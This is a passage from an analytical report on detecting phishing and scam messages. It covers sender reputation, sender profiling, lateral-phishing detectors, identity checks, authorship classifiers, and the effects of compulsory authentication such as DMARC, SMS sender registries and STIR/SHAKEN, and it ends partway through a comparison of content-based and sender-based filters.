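These results probably overstate how well SNARE works. Hao and colleagues used McAfee's reputation scores as the correct answers and kept only the messages about which McAfee was certain. The data also comes from a period when networks of infected home computers sent most spam. The researchers were already concerned about spam from webmail accounts. Webmail servers also send large amounts of legitimate mail, so a server's behaviour reveals little about which customers are sending spam.

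### Profiles of individual senders

A filter can also compare a message with earlier mail from the same person. Gascon, Ullrich and colleagues (2018) did this in *Reading Between The Lines* without using the text of the messages. They wanted to detect forged From addresses, and fewer than 5% of the emails they collected had a DKIM signature.

The sender profiles use 46 types of trait. Thirteen reflect the sender's habits, such as the number and order of attachments. Another 22 come from the mail program, such as whether it puts the From field before or after the subject. The remaining 11 come from the delivery route, such as the time zones of the servers.

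Each possible trait becomes a 1 if it is present in an email and a 0 if it is absent. Gascon and colleagues tested two classifiers, nearest-neighbour and a support vector machine. Nearest-neighbour counts the traits on which a new email differs from each earlier email in the mailbox, then predicts the sender from the closest matches. If the prediction doesn't match the From address, the filter flags the email. Nearest-neighbour can work with a single earlier email from the sender. The support vector machine learns a boundary around each sender's mail and needs at least five earlier emails.

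The researchers used 760,603 emails from 17,381 senders, taken from 92 mailboxes. They imitated forgeries by relabelling real emails from elsewhere with the name of a sender the recipient knew. The table gives recall at a false positive rate of 0.01%, or one legitimate email in 10,000.

| Source of the imitation forgery | Nearest-neighbour | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|
| An unrelated sender | 90.9% | 92.4% |
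| Someone else at the sender's domain | 72.7% | 78.1% |
| The sender's own mail to other people | 48.1% | 30.1% |

The low false positive rate is impressive, but the unrelated senders weren't trying to imitate anyone. A real forger could at least choose the same mail program as the victim's colleague. The delivery route would be harder to copy, and it had the most influence on the support vector machine's decisions.

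In the last row, the "forgeries" were genuine emails from the right sender, yet the classifiers still flagged 30% to 48% of them. The profiles must therefore partly describe how a person's mail to one recipient differs from their mail to others. This could help detect a compromised account that writes to unfamiliar people, but could also cause false alarms when an honest colleague writes to someone new.

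Gascon and colleagues also removed every sender with only one email, because they needed one email for training and another for testing. Their results therefore don't cover a sender's first email.

### New names and compromised colleagues

First contacts are so common that a filter can't treat all of them as suspicious. *Detecting Credential Spearphishing Attacks in Enterprise Settings* (Ho, Sharma and colleagues, 2017) examined 372.5 million emails from nearly four years at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in the United States. More than 60% of the sender names appeared in three emails or fewer. Flagging every new name that never became a regular correspondent would have produced over 1.1 million alerts, many for conference invitations, mailing list notices and other harmless mail.

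Familiar names were nearly as troublesome. Among names that appeared on over 100 emails, 52% were linked to more than one address, because people also write from home and different people share names like John Smith. About 1.35 million emails paired a known name with an address not previously seen with it.

The researchers therefore combined the sender's record with logs of the links that employees clicked and records of logins from new places. They had the emails' headers but not their text. A link to a rarely visited website is more suspicious if it comes from a little-known sender, or from a colleague who has just logged in from an unusual city.

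The scoring method needs no labelled attacks. It gives an event one point for every other event that is no more suspicious than it is on any feature, then sends the highest-scoring events to an analyst. An event that is odd in one way but ordinary in others therefore tends to score low.

The system detected 17 attack campaigns. Six were among the seven successful ones the laboratory already knew about, nine had failed, and two had succeeded without anyone noticing. It produced fewer than ten alerts a day on average, and an analyst could check a month's worth in 15 minutes. Standard methods using the same features would have needed at least nine times as many alerts to find the same attacks. But the system depends on web traffic logs that many organisations don't keep. It also relies on clicks, so an employee may already have opened the fake page when the alert arrives.

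In *Detecting and Characterizing Lateral Phishing at Scale*, Ho, Cidon and colleagues (2019) used only the emails themselves to look for lateral phishing, which an attacker sends from one employee's compromised account to other people. They collected 113 million emails sent in 2018 from employee accounts at 92 organisations, including 1,902 known lateral phishing emails from 154 compromised accounts.

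The most useful clue was the number of recipients. In the training data, 95% of the compromised accounts whose attacks users had reported sent phishing to at least 25 people. The detector combined the recipient count with other features, including features of the message's lure and link. The researchers trained it on three months of mail from 52 organisations and tested it on four later months of mail from all 92. The detector found 87.3% of the known attacks and raised fewer than four false alarms per million emails.

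At that rate, an organisation whose employees send 10,000 emails a day would get one false alarm about every 25 days. *That Ain't You* (2014), by Stringhini and Thonnard, proposed an earlier system for the same problem, IdentityMailer, which checks mail against a profile of each employee's habits before it leaves the organisation. Ho and colleagues put IdentityMailer's false positive rate at 1% to 10%, which would give the same organisation at least 100 false alarms a day.

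The 87.3% is less certain, because an attack that neither users nor the detector noticed would not appear in the data. An attacker who sent one accountant a single payment request would leave few of the signs that the detector uses. Ho and colleagues also limited the detector to emails with malicious links, which excluded the 40 known emails with a fake wire transfer or malicious attachment.

Attackers already imitate some habits of the people whose accounts they steal. More than 80% of the attacks took place during the account owner's normal working hours. Some attackers also answered recipients who asked whether an email was genuine, then deleted the evidence from the mailbox. Imitating working hours takes almost no effort, but limiting a campaign to the owner's usual number of recipients would be a much bigger sacrifice for an attacker, because it would mean fewer victims.

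### Checking the claimed identity

Sender history doesn't reveal whether a new address belongs to the organisation named in the message. *PiMRef* describes a detector of the same name that checks this directly. It raises an alert when

sender's domain ∉ official domains of the claimed identity AND the message asks for an action

A language model much smaller than a chatbot marks the words that state who the sender is and what the reader should do. The detector then looks up the claimed organisation in a list of official email domains. If the sender claims to be from the recipient's own organisation, the detector compares the sender's domain with the recipient's.

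The attacker claims to be from Northfield but sends the fake payroll email from northfield-payroll.example. The detector would flag it even if that domain had sent harmless mail for months. Polite wording wouldn't help if the attacker still claimed to be from Northfield and made a recognisable request. Invisible characters don't work because the detector turns the email into an image and reads the visible text.

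The developers tested it on several collections:

| Emails | Result |
|---|---|
| 2,053 older phishing emails | 91.2% caught |
| 794 phishing emails from 2023–2024 | 93.1% caught |
| 14,672 personalised emails written by language models | 86.4% caught |
| 1,868 phishing emails from a university's spam feed | 80.5% caught |
| 2,103 legitimate emails | 1.19% wrongly flagged |
| 90,155 legitimate emails from other collections | 0.28% wrongly flagged |

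The paper's abstract gives a false positive rate of 0.81%, but the detailed results show 25 errors in 2,103 emails, or 1.19%. The spam-feed result is also biased, because a conventional filter had already flagged every email in that collection.

Most of the 250 errors in the largest legitimate collection came from organisations that send mail through another company. *The Wall Street Journal*, for example, sent newsletters from its parent company's domain. Exempting the ten most frequent senders removed 216 of the errors. The exemption would apply only when a particular address claimed a particular identity, so the same address couldn't use it to impersonate a bank.

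Both parts of the rule were necessary. Removing the requirement that the message contain a request for action raised the false positive rate from 1.19% to 13.79%. Removing the check on internal identities lowered recall on the older phishing emails from 91.2% to 64.9%, which means many of the attackers had posed as the recipient's colleagues.

The detector can't check an identity that the message doesn't state, so a message like "Hi, are you available?" gets past it. An email from a compromised account also gets past it, because the claimed identity matches the domain. The detector also relies on DMARC to stop anyone from forging the official domain.

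Small organisations are another gap. The developers started with 5,600 organisations that phishers commonly impersonate, and their software found official domains for 3,650 of them. It can look up other organisations in about seven minutes each, but it leaves an identity unresolved if it can't find enough evidence. A local plumber who uses a free webmail address may have no official domain to find.

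### Recognising a colleague's writing

If the domain is genuine but the account may be compromised, a filter can check whether the account's owner wrote the message. Dube (2025) trained a separate classifier for each of two Enron employees, using 369 emails from each, in *Per-sender neural network classifiers for email authorship validation*. The better of the two designs tested was a small neural network that learned from sequences of characters rather than whole words. It also needed emails that the employee didn't write, for comparison.

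| Employee | Inauthentic emails | Inauthentic emails caught | Genuine emails wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Language-model rewrites of the employee's emails | 83 of 86 | 2 of 62 |
| First | Other Enron employees' emails | 86 of 86 | 2 of 62 |
| First | Both of these, plus payment-fraud emails | 205 of 205 | 3 of 73 |
| Second | The same mixture | 205 of 205 | 4 of 73 |

The network caught almost all the inauthentic emails, but it also flagged 3% to 5% of the genuine ones. An employee who sends 40 emails a day would trigger one or two false alarms daily. The test sets are too small to estimate the rate precisely, but it is thousands of times higher than the rate for Ho and colleagues' detector. Dube recommends using the network's output as one signal among several, which is more realistic than blocking mail based on that output alone.

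A language model that imitates the employee would probably defeat this kind of classifier, but Dube didn't test one, leaving such attacks to future work. He asked GPT-4 to rewrite the emails in the tone of *The New York Times*, which made them less like the employee's own. An attacker would instead ask for the employee's usual style. In a simpler word-count classifier, "Thanks", "FYI", "Dear" and "Sincerely" were informative, which suggests that part of the task was telling casual emails from formal ones.

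An attacker who has taken over an account can learn to imitate its owner from the hundreds of messages in the sent folder. The attacker could also train a copy of the classifier. One training run took Dube about 11 minutes on an ordinary Apple computer. A language model could then write 20 versions of the request, and the attacker could send the one that the copy scored as most authentic, without testing any messages on the real filter.

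An attacker can change a message's style as easily as any other part of its wording. The classifier would still catch attackers who don't bother to imitate anyone. Ho and colleagues found that only 7% of the lateral phishing attacks they studied used targeted messages, so such attackers were common in 2018. Language models have since made imitation much easier.

### Cheap names and honest newcomers

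Reputation systems have trouble with senders who can easily change their names. Friedman and Resnick analysed the general problem in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). In their model, people repeatedly meet random partners and choose whether to cooperate or cheat. Anyone can discard a bad reputation by taking a new name, so if everyone trusts newcomers, cheating and starting again is profitable.

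Cooperation can survive if newcomers have to accept poor treatment until they have a good record. Friedman and Resnick proved that, in their model, no stable arrangement can sustain significantly more cooperation than this one. Honest newcomers are therefore treated poorly because other newcomers may be dishonest, and a better scoring formula can't entirely remove this disadvantage.

For email, starting again pays if

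G > c + w

where G is what an attacker earns from a domain before filters learn to distrust it, c is the price of the next domain, and w is the cost of earning trust for it. Phishing domains cost less than five dollars on average, so c hardly matters. A provider can raise w by distrusting new domains for longer, but honest newcomers then have to wait as well.

The delay may hurt honest newcomers more than attackers. Suppose a new bakery sends 30 invoices a month, each asking the customer to "confirm" a payment to its "bank". Those two words add 2.7 to the score in Northfield's filter. Under the reputation formula above, the bakery would need 171 harmless messages on record before an invoice got through. But the record covers only the past 90 days, so it would never contain more than about 90 messages, and the filter would block the invoices indefinitely. An attacker with automated accounts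 could send 171 harmless messages in an afternoon.

A provider can reduce this unfairness by giving more weight to signs that are hard to automate, such as a reply from a long-standing customer. It can also exempt senders the recipient has already written to. The bakery could send its invoices through an established company and benefit from that company's record, though it would share the consequences if other customers sent spam.

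Friedman and Resnick also considered an entry fee. A fee of $50 per domain would be a small expense for a business that keeps its domain for ten years, but a large one for a spammer who needs a new domain every day. It would exclude some poor but honest senders, and it wouldn't affect attackers who steal accounts.

Filters that rely on a sender's record put anonymous senders at a disadvantage. A whistleblower may deliberately use an address with no history, since building a record would make them easier to trace. A large webmail service partly solves this problem, because the message reaches the recipient's filter from the service's established domain. The service then has to decide which new accounts to trust, and if it asks for a phone number, the whistleblower loses some anonymity.

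Friedman and Resnick's more ambitious proposal was a free pseudonym that nobody could replace. A trusted organisation would issue one to each person, using encryption so that it couldn't link the pseudonym to the person. A spammer who ruined a pseudonym's reputation couldn't get another, while the whistleblower would remain anonymous. The difficult part would be checking that each applicant was a real person who didn't already have one.

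### The servers behind the new names

Changing domain names is less useful to an attacker who keeps using the same servers, because a filter can give a new domain a provisional score based on its hosting company, its neighbours and the other domains on the same server. Attackers were already switching to new domains daily when Antonakakis, Perdisci and colleagues proposed a more adaptable alternative to fixed blocklists in *Building a Dynamic Reputation System for DNS*.

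Cofense's 2025 figures on one-off links suggest that attackers commonly reuse infrastructure. Combined, the figures imply that about 71% of the links that began an infection were new but led back to known infrastructure, and fewer than 5% were new links to new infrastructure.

Cofense sells the kind of threat data that these figures make look valuable. The figures also omit how many legitimate links use the same infrastructure, which a filter needs to know. If the attackers rented space from a major cloud company, they would share it with millions of legitimate websites, so recognising the company would reveal very little. A server that hosts only phishing would be much stronger evidence.

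Scoring a domain's infrastructure also shifts part of the newcomer penalty from new domains to domains on cheap hosting. If the bakery chose the least expensive web host, its first invoice might start with a bad score because of the host's other customers.

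## What happened where sender authentication became compulsory?

A failed authentication check is better evidence of fraud when honest senders rarely fail it. In Northfield's filter, a DMARC failure added as much as 2.6 to a message's score. If 1% of legitimate mail failed instead of 5%, that maximum would rise to 4.2. Recipients get much of this benefit while senders do the work, which is one argument for making authentication compulsory. Regulators and large mailbox providers have now tried this for phone calls, text messages and email.

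| Rule | In force from | Who must comply | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed caller identity, United States | 30 June 2021 | Phone companies | The call often still arrives, unsigned |
| Sender registry for text messages, Singapore | 31 January 2023 | Organisations that send under a name | A "Likely-SCAM" label |
| Google's and Yahoo's bulk-sender rules | February 2024 | Bulk senders of email | Spam folder or rejection |
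| Microsoft's bulk-sender rules | 5 May 2025 | Bulk senders of email | Spam folder or rejection |
| Sender register for text messages, Australia | 1 July 2026 | Organisations that send under a name | An "Unverified" label |

### Less unauthenticated email

Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* applies the bulk-sender rules to anyone who sends 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts. These senders need SPF, DKIM and a DMARC record, though the DMARC policy can be "none". Microsoft uses the same threshold for its consumer mail services. According to Microsoft's *Fix NDR error "550 5.7.515" in Outlook.com*, both SPF and DKIM must pass, although DMARC itself needs only one to pass.

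Google later reported that Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages and that senders sent 265 billion fewer of them in 2024, according to Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*. If both figures cover the same period, the total fell from about 408 billion to 143 billion. In 2022, Google had begun requiring some form of authentication for all mail sent to Gmail. Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* credits that earlier rule with a 75% fall in unauthenticated mail, so the bulk-sender rules probably reduced what remained.

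Falls this large would be hard to explain without the rules, but they don't show whether phishing fell. If a shop sends 20,000 unsigned newsletters a day in 2023 and signs them in 2024, the count of unauthenticated messages drops by 20,000 a day without any reduction in phishing. The fake payroll email from northfield-payroll.example passed DMARC, so it was never in the count. Its sender also wouldn't need to write to anywhere near 5,000 people.

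9to5Google (2024) quotes Google as saying that 35% fewer scams reached Gmail inboxes in the first month of the 2024 holiday season than a year earlier. Google credited its new AI models, including a language model that helped block 20% more spam. The bulk-sender rules also took effect between those two periods and may have contributed to the drop, but the figure doesn't isolate their effect.

### DMARC records without protection

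DMARC records became much more common after the rules were introduced. Czybik and colleagues found them on 22.6% of the million most popular domains in early 2023. *From Matrix to Metrics* (Länge, Ballreich and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 measurement of about 50% for a similar list.

Some of that growth would have happened anyway. APNIC's *The D(M)ARC side of the email reporting system* (2024) describes a scan of 280 million domains in which the share with DMARC had risen by about 30% in a year, probably before the rules had much effect. At that rate, a share of 22.6% would have grown to 38% in two years. The comparison is rough because most of the 280 million domains are obscure, and DMARC use among popular domains may have been growing at a different rate.

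Most of the new records do little to stop forgery. In the 2025 measurement that Länge and colleagues cite, fewer than 20% of domains had a DMARC policy of "quarantine" or "reject" for failing mail. dmarcian's *The Rise of DMARC Adoption* reports that the vast majority of domains that joined in the 2024 surge kept their policy at "none", which requests no action against such mail. dmarcian sells help with moving to stricter policies, but independent data is consistent with its report.

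Länge and colleagues scanned 100,000 popular domains every day from April to December 2025, a period that includes the start of Microsoft's rules. The share with a DMARC record rose from 55.6% to 58.4%. At the start, 51.2% of the valid records gave recipients no protection, often because the policy was "none". In 26.7%, the domain's owner asked receivers to reject every forgery.

During those eight months, 4,069 domains adopted DMARC for the first time in the data, and 63% of them began with a setting that gave no protection. That is a sensible first step if the owner studies the reports and then tightens the policy, but half of this group hadn't asked for reports. Those owners get neither protection from forgeries nor information about them, and they most likely published a record because a mailbox provider required it.

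### Singapore's registry for text messages

A text message can display a name, such as "MyBank", where the sender's phone number would normally appear. Singapore's telecoms regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), set up a registry of these names in March 2022, after a pilot and a surge in text-message scams. Joining was voluntary. Phone companies blocked messages that misused a registered name, but a scammer could still use an unregistered one. IMDA (2022) counted just over 120 members by August.

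IMDA's *Anti Scam Measures* describes compulsory sender registration, under which messages from unregistered names have been labelled "Likely-SCAM" since 31 January 2023. The number of registered organisations rose from 198 in October 2022 to nearly 4,000 in December 2023.

IMDA reports that text-message scams fell by 64% between the last quarter of 2021 and the second quarter of 2022, while registration was still voluntary. In a later summary, IMDA reports a 70% fall in the three months after registration became compulsory, and attributes that fall to the registry.

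The registry probably helped, since it removed the easiest way to impersonate a bank by text message. But the 64% fall is measured from the middle of a surge, some of which would have passed without any new rule. Phone companies also began scanning text messages for scams inside their networks in 2022, and the government proposed this scanning and compulsory registration as a single package. Because the two measures arrived at nearly the same time, the national totals can't separate their effects.

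### Did the scammers move elsewhere?

Police figures are a poor test of displacement because text messages accounted for only about 8% of Singapore's scam cases in 2022. A 70% fall in those cases would reduce the total by less than 6%, and ordinary growth in investment or shopping scams could easily hide a drop that small.

Total scam cases fell from 51,501 in 2024 to 37,308 in 2025. The Online Citizen's *Scam cases in Singapore fall 27.6 per cent in first recorded decrease* (2026) reports that this was the first decline since police began reporting scams separately in 2023. The total therefore didn't fall in 2024, even though text-message scams had dropped sharply the year before. Scammers may have moved to other channels, or scams on those channels may have been growing for unrelated reasons. The 2025 decline came too late to credit to the registry with any confidence. The average loss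 per case rose that year, from about S$21,800 to S$24,500, so scammers may have concentrated on larger frauds.

Singapore's phone data contains a better hint of displacement. In December 2022, phone companies began blocking calls from abroad that displayed a Singapore number. There were about 700 million such calls in the first nine months of 2022 and 18 million in the same months of 2023, a fall of 97%. Over the same period, the total number of international calls that the companies blocked doubled to more than 300 million. Only 12 million of those displayed a Singapore number, so at least 288 million displayed a foreign one, compared with at most about 150 million the year before. Some callers had presumably switched from local numbers to foreign ones. Better detection of robocalls (automated calls that play a recording) could account for part of the increase.

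If that is what happened, the rule still made the scams less convincing, because a call from an unfamiliar foreign number is a poorer imitation of a Singapore bank.

### Australia's register

Australia adopted a similar system on 1 July 2026. The Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA) explains in *Important information for Australian telcos* (2025) that the word "Unverified" replaces any unregistered sender name and that recipients' phones group all such messages in one thread. Phone companies and message providers based in Australia that don't take part have their messages blocked. The maximum penalty is A$250,000 for each contravention, according to ACMA's *SMS Sender ID Register goes live to help protect Australians from scams* (2026).

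ACMA's *Some text messages to look different from 1 July* (2026) provides a baseline for later comparisons. Australians lost nearly A$18 million to text-message scams in the previous year, and organisations had registered more than 17,000 names shortly before the launch. After three months of operation, it is too early to judge the effect, particularly on losses, because a few large frauds can change the total.

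### Signed phone calls

Under the STIR/SHAKEN standards, the phone company that places a call on the network attaches a digital signature for the caller's number and one of three attestation levels, and the company that delivers the call verifies them. Level A means the signing company knows its customer and has verified the customer's right to use the number. Level B means it knows the customer but hasn't verified the right to the number. Level C means it can vouch for neither, as with most calls from abroad. An order (Federal Register, 2020) made the system compulsory from 30 June 2021 on the parts of US phone networks that use internet technology.

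Coverage is still incomplete. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026), based on calls received by hundreds of phone companies, found that 54.8% of calls arrived with a signature, up from TransNexus' figure of 42.3% in April. The company sells software for blocking robocalls. Its August data allows a rough estimate of how many robocalls carry a signature:

| Attestation level | Share of all calls | Robocalls within the level | Signed robocalls per 10,000 calls |
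|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33.8% | 1.6% | 54 |
| B | 5.7% | 3.8% | 22 |
| C | 8.0% | 7.8% | 62 |

Each figure in the last column is the product of the two before it, and the column adds up to 138. TransNexus puts robocalls at 3.2% of "all calls", or 320 in 10,000, so 138 of them, about 43%, would be signed. This estimate fails if "all calls" means all signed calls, which is possible because the chart covers signed robocalls. The three levels also add up to 47.5%, not 54.8%, so the figures are not fully consistent.

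The split between levels doesn't depend on the 3.2% figure. About 39% of the signed robocalls had level A, compared with 72% of the other signed calls. In a filter like Northfield's, an A would lower a call's score by about 0.6 and a C would raise it by about 1.0. Both are useful, but neither would be enough to decide a doubtful case.

Robocalls include lawful calls, such as appointment reminders, but the evidence on illegal calls is worse. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a set of proposals from the US telecoms regulator, cites an industry filing in which the company Numeracle reported that 48% of illegal calls carry level A. It also cites an American Bankers Association analysis of 12,900 calls that forged the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers. More than half of those calls had level A or B.

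### Why so many unwanted calls carry good signatures

The phone company decides which attestation level to give a customer who is paying it. *Spoofing Against Spoofing* (2023) points out that the system authenticates only the carrier, so all information about the caller depends on trusting the carrier. ARC had a similar weakness in email.

Some companies abuse the arrangement. According to one filing that the FCC cites, 25 carriers account for 80% of illegal calls, while the FCC's database lists nearly 10,900 providers. TransNexus found that the ten signers with the highest share of robocalls gave level A to 71% of their calls in August.

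Other signing companies are careless or don't know enough about the caller. A business may get its numbers from one company and place calls through another, or buy its phone service from a reseller that the signing company knows only as a wholesale customer. Lingo Telecom gave level A to 3,978 calls that played a fake recording of President Biden's voice, after its customer had simply certified that it had a right to use the numbers. Another filing covers calls from invalid numbers, which should never get an A because nobody has the right to use those numbers. In the first half of 2025, certain large carriers gave an A to about 8% of these calls, and smaller carriers gave one to 57%.

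A correctly signed call can also arrive unsigned, because signatures don't survive links that use pre-internet technology. BriefGlance's *Robocall Mitigation Gap Widens Between US Telecom Giants and Smaller Carriers*, a summary of an industry report, says that 85% of traffic between the largest carriers was signed in 2025, compared with 17.5% between smaller ones. A missing signature may therefore reflect the call's route more than the caller.

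There is little sign that the rule has greatly reduced unwanted calls. *Robocalls* (2026) describes a 2023 study that collected 232,723 robocalls over 23 months on phone lines set up to attract them. Robocalls were declining at the time, but the callers had adapted to STIR/SHAKEN. By November 2025, the trade associations INCOMPAS and CCA (2025) were telling the FCC that the level of illegal robocalls remained high. Signatures do help investigators trace a call to the company that let it onto the network, even when the attestation is wrong.

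### Lost messages and mislabelled senders

Compulsory checks also catch honest senders who make mistakes. Google began rejecting more noncompliant mail in November 2025, and Windows Report's *Microsoft brings strict rules for bulk sending of Outlook emails* quotes Microsoft's decision to reject failing messages instead of sending them to the junk folder. Rejection at least alerts the sender, whereas a message in the junk folder may go unnoticed. Google's figure of 265 billion doesn't separate blocked fraud, blocked newsletters and mail that now arrives with a signature, so it can't be used to estimate how much legitimate mail was lost.

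In the scans by Länge and colleagues, 159 domains went from having no DMARC record to the strictest setting and back to none over eight months. Some of the owners may have found that receivers were refusing their legitimate mail. Others may not have changed anything, because the researchers counted a domain as having no record whenever a technical fault kept them from reading it.

The 5,000-message threshold exempts most small senders of email, but not all. A volunteer-run mailing list with 5,000 subscribers on Gmail reaches it with a single post. OneSignal, which sends messages for other companies, says that Google and Yahoo classify a domain as a bulk sender permanently, even if its volume later falls. Many senders were also unaware of the new requirements, including 36.9% of respondents to a survey by the email company Mailgun.

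Text-message registers have no such threshold. ACMA's *Small businesses and community groups urged to act before SMS changes* (2026) warned that messages from any organisation with an unregistered name would appear alongside possible scams. If a dental clinic missed the deadline, its reminders could appear in the same thread as a fake parcel notice, and some patients would reasonably ignore both.

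Deaf callers in the United States face a similar risk. Many use a video relay service, in which an interpreter places the call. Convo, which runs one, told the FCC that these calls might receive level C and that phone companies might then block them or mark them as spam. The callers would have no way to improve their level, even though they had done nothing wrong.

### Who writes the rules

Three companies wrote the bulk-sender rules, but anyone who runs a newsletter has to treat them almost as law. Gmail alone has more than 2.5 billion users (Wen, 2024, *Email scams surge over the holiday*), so a sender can't realistically refuse to comply. Yahoo doesn't publish its threshold for bulk senders. DMARCguard quotes the company as saying only that a bulk sender is one with "a significant volume of mail".

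Regulators have to work more openly. IMDA held a public consultation before making registration compulsory, and the FCC has asked for comments on its latest proposals. Phone companies that lose permission to sign calls can already appeal to the FCC. These procedures also slow regulators down. The FCC was still proposing to write the attestation levels into its rules almost five years after the system became compulsory, while Google and Yahoo went from announcement to enforcement in a few months.

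The providers' private rules accept a policy of "none", which mainly helps the providers by tying each bulk sender to a domain they can reward or punish. Recipients benefit indirectly, through better filtering, but the owner of a forged domain benefits much less. The rules might be easier to accept if they clearly protected people from forgery.

### Effects that can be credited to the rules

A 2017 directive required US federal agencies to adopt DMARC and move to a policy of "reject". *The Coverage Gap* (2026) reports that their adoption rose from about 14% to more than 91% within eighteen months. Studies of domains in general still found adoption below 5% before 2019, so the wider trend can't explain the increase. A mandate can therefore lead to strict policies, not only token ones, at least when it demands them and covers a limited group.

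The case that the rule caused the change is almost as strong for the fall in unauthenticated mail to Gmail and for Singapore's 97% fall in calls from abroad that showed local numbers. Each rule acted directly on what was being counted, and the fall was quick and large.

None of the fraud figures has a comparison group. Singapore's registry probably reduced text-message scams, but it is unknown how much of the 70% fall it caused. The 35% fall in scams reaching Gmail inboxes coincided with the bulk-sender rules but has not been shown to result from them. STIR/SHAKEN has not clearly reduced US robocalls.

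Australia could produce better evidence, because its register covers names but not ordinary phone numbers, as Smstools' *SMS Regulations Australia* explains. If scams sent under names fall and those sent from numbers stay level, the register has probably prevented some. If scams from numbers rise by about as much as the others fall, the scammers have only switched from names to numbers. A fall in both would suggest another cause, such as better filtering by the phone companies.

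## Does content or sender evidence hold up better against an adapting attacker?

Compulsory authentication made forged addresses rarer, but attackers could still change anything the checks didn't cover. A direct comparison of content and sender evidence would have to let an attacker target both. In most published experiments, the attacker targets only one, which makes the other look stronger.

### A filter that compares the parts of an email

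*PhishSigma++* (Shang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter based on the idea that a phisher can rewrite the text of an email more easily than the relations between its parts. For example, if an email claims to come from a bank but its sender address and link belong to some other domain, new wording doesn't remove that conflict.

The filter, also called PhishSigma++, extracts 40 types of item from each email. Eighteen come from the headers, links and attachments. These include the sender's domain, the Reply-To address and a link's real destination. Two more are the subject and the body. The other 20 are categories of keywords, such as expressions of urgency or mentions of money transfers.

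The filter then compares items of different types using five measures of similarity. These check whether two strings are identical, whether one contains the other, how long a run of characters they share, how many words they share, and how close they are in length. It keeps only the highest score for each pair of types:

w(A, B) = highest of the five scores between any item of type A and any item of type B

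It also counts how often each type occurs, up to five. This gives 40 × 40 = 1,600 numbers per email. A search procedure selects the most useful ones, and a support vector machine uses them to label the email.

Shang and colleagues tested the filter on 29,142 emails, half of them malicious. They then padded the malicious emails with text from legitimate ones, until up to 80% of each body was innocent. The table gives F1 scores for different amounts of padding:

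| Filter | No padding | 40% padding | 80% padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhishSigma++ | 0.9675 | 0.9642 | 0.9579 |
| DistilBERT | 0.9367 | 0.7395 | 0.7284 |
| A larger transformer, BERT | 0.8584 | 0.7083 | 0.6851 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.8692 | 0.7925 | 0.4956 |
| SpamBayes, a word-based Bayesian filter | 0.9672 | 0.3299 | 0.0243 |

Recall, the share of malicious emails caught, shows the damage more clearly. The legitimate emails had no padding, so the number of false alarms should have stayed about the same. On that assumption, recall fell to about 1% for SpamBayes, from 94% to about 61% for DistilBERT, and from 96% to about 94% for PhishSigma++.

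This is strong evidence that a filter can resist padding, but much weaker evidence for relying on the sender, because PhishSigma++ had several advantages in the test.

### Why the padding test favours PhishSigma++

The attack changed only the body, so the 18 types of header, link and attachment evidence kept nearly all their original values. Shang and colleagues excluded forged headers, disguised links and the abuse of authenticated domains from the experiment. They also assume the attacker can't control the results of SPF, DKIM and DMARC, but anyone who registers a lookalike domain can make all three pass.

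PhishSigma++ uses neither those results nor any record of the sender's past behaviour. The attacker fills in most of its sender fields, such as the display name and Reply-To address. *MeAJOR Corpus* (2025), which describes a collection of phishing emails for training detectors, notes that attackers often spoof or manipulate header data. A header field is therefore good evidence about the sender only if someone else wrote or verified it.

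The filter may resist padding because of its keyword counts rather than the headers. Adding text can't lower those counts, so "urgent" counts as much in a long email as in a short one. A monotonic classifier resists padding for the same reason, and it uses only content. A polite rewrite would remove the keywords, but Shang and colleagues didn't test one, and they didn't report results for the headers or the keywords alone.

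The relations between items also contributed less than the design suggests. A version that only counted the items in each email had an F1 of 0.9372 on unpadded mail, and comparing the items raised this to 0.9675.

A lookalike domain could defeat some of the comparisons. The domain northfield-payroll.example contains the whole word "Northfield", so if the filter ignores capital letters, the measure of shared characters gives the highest possible score, 1. The fake payroll email's domain would then seem to match its claimed sender.

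The paper's example of a mismatch has a similar problem. It compares the brand "HarborView Capital" with the domain account-review-mail.malicious and reports a score of about 0.05, low enough to count as a conflict. But the brand has 18 characters and the domain 29, so the length measure alone gives 0.62. Since the filter keeps the highest score, the published formula would miss the conflict. The actual program may differ from the formula.

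PhishSigma++ also had an advantage in training, because Shang and colleagues refitted it on the padded mail but tested the two transformers as released. They argue that further training would have made it hard to separate those models' robustness from the effects of tuning. This is a reasonable way to measure how much performance a released model loses, but it compares a refitted model with two that were not. Refitting can't explain the whole gap, because the naive Bayes filter was also refitted and still fell to 0.4956.

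### Recognising the collection instead of the attack

The most serious problem is that most of the legitimate emails came from Enron and most of the malicious ones came from two phishing collections, so a filter could do well by recognising which collection an email came from.

Headers make it especially easy to recognise which collection an email came from. EnronData's *CALO Enron Email Dataset* says that the widely used Enron release lacks attachments and some headers, and that its original message identifiers have been replaced. Cormack and Lynam, in *TREC 2005 Spam Track Overview*, rejected an early version of the Enron collection for a filter test because of similar damage. PhishSigma++ uses the server route, the message identifier's domain and attachment data. All of these may reveal that an email came from Enron, and padding the body doesn't change them.

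The results for each collection fit this explanation:

| Collection | Contents | Correctly labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Enron | 11,419 legitimate | 99.7% |
| Phishing Pot | 7,893 phishing | 98.9% |
| Nazario | 4,818 phishing | 99.1% |
| SpamAssassin | 3,152 legitimate | 89.1% |
| SpamAssassin | 1,860 spam | 73.4% |

SpamAssassin is the only collection that supplied both kinds of mail, so recognising that an email came from it wouldn't reveal the correct label. PhishSigma++ correctly classified about 83% of SpamAssassin's emails and 99% of those in the other three collections combined. It wrongly flagged 10.9% of SpamAssassin's legitimate emails, compared with 0.3% of Enron's.

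Shang and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to SpamAssassin's older commercial and bulk mail. This is also plausible, since advertising spam differs from phishing. They acknowledge that their method may overestimate performance if an email's source predicts its label. Training and testing the filter on SpamAssassin alone would help separate the two explanations.

### When text did better than links

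*AURA* seems to support the opposite conclusion. Its detector has two parts that can also work separately. One part reads the links in an email, and the other is a DistilBERT model that reads the subject and body. The table gives the average of the F1 scores for malicious and legitimate mail:

| Evidence | Familiar mail | Nazario phishing | Spam-trap mail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links only | 0.549 | 0.459 | 0.334 |
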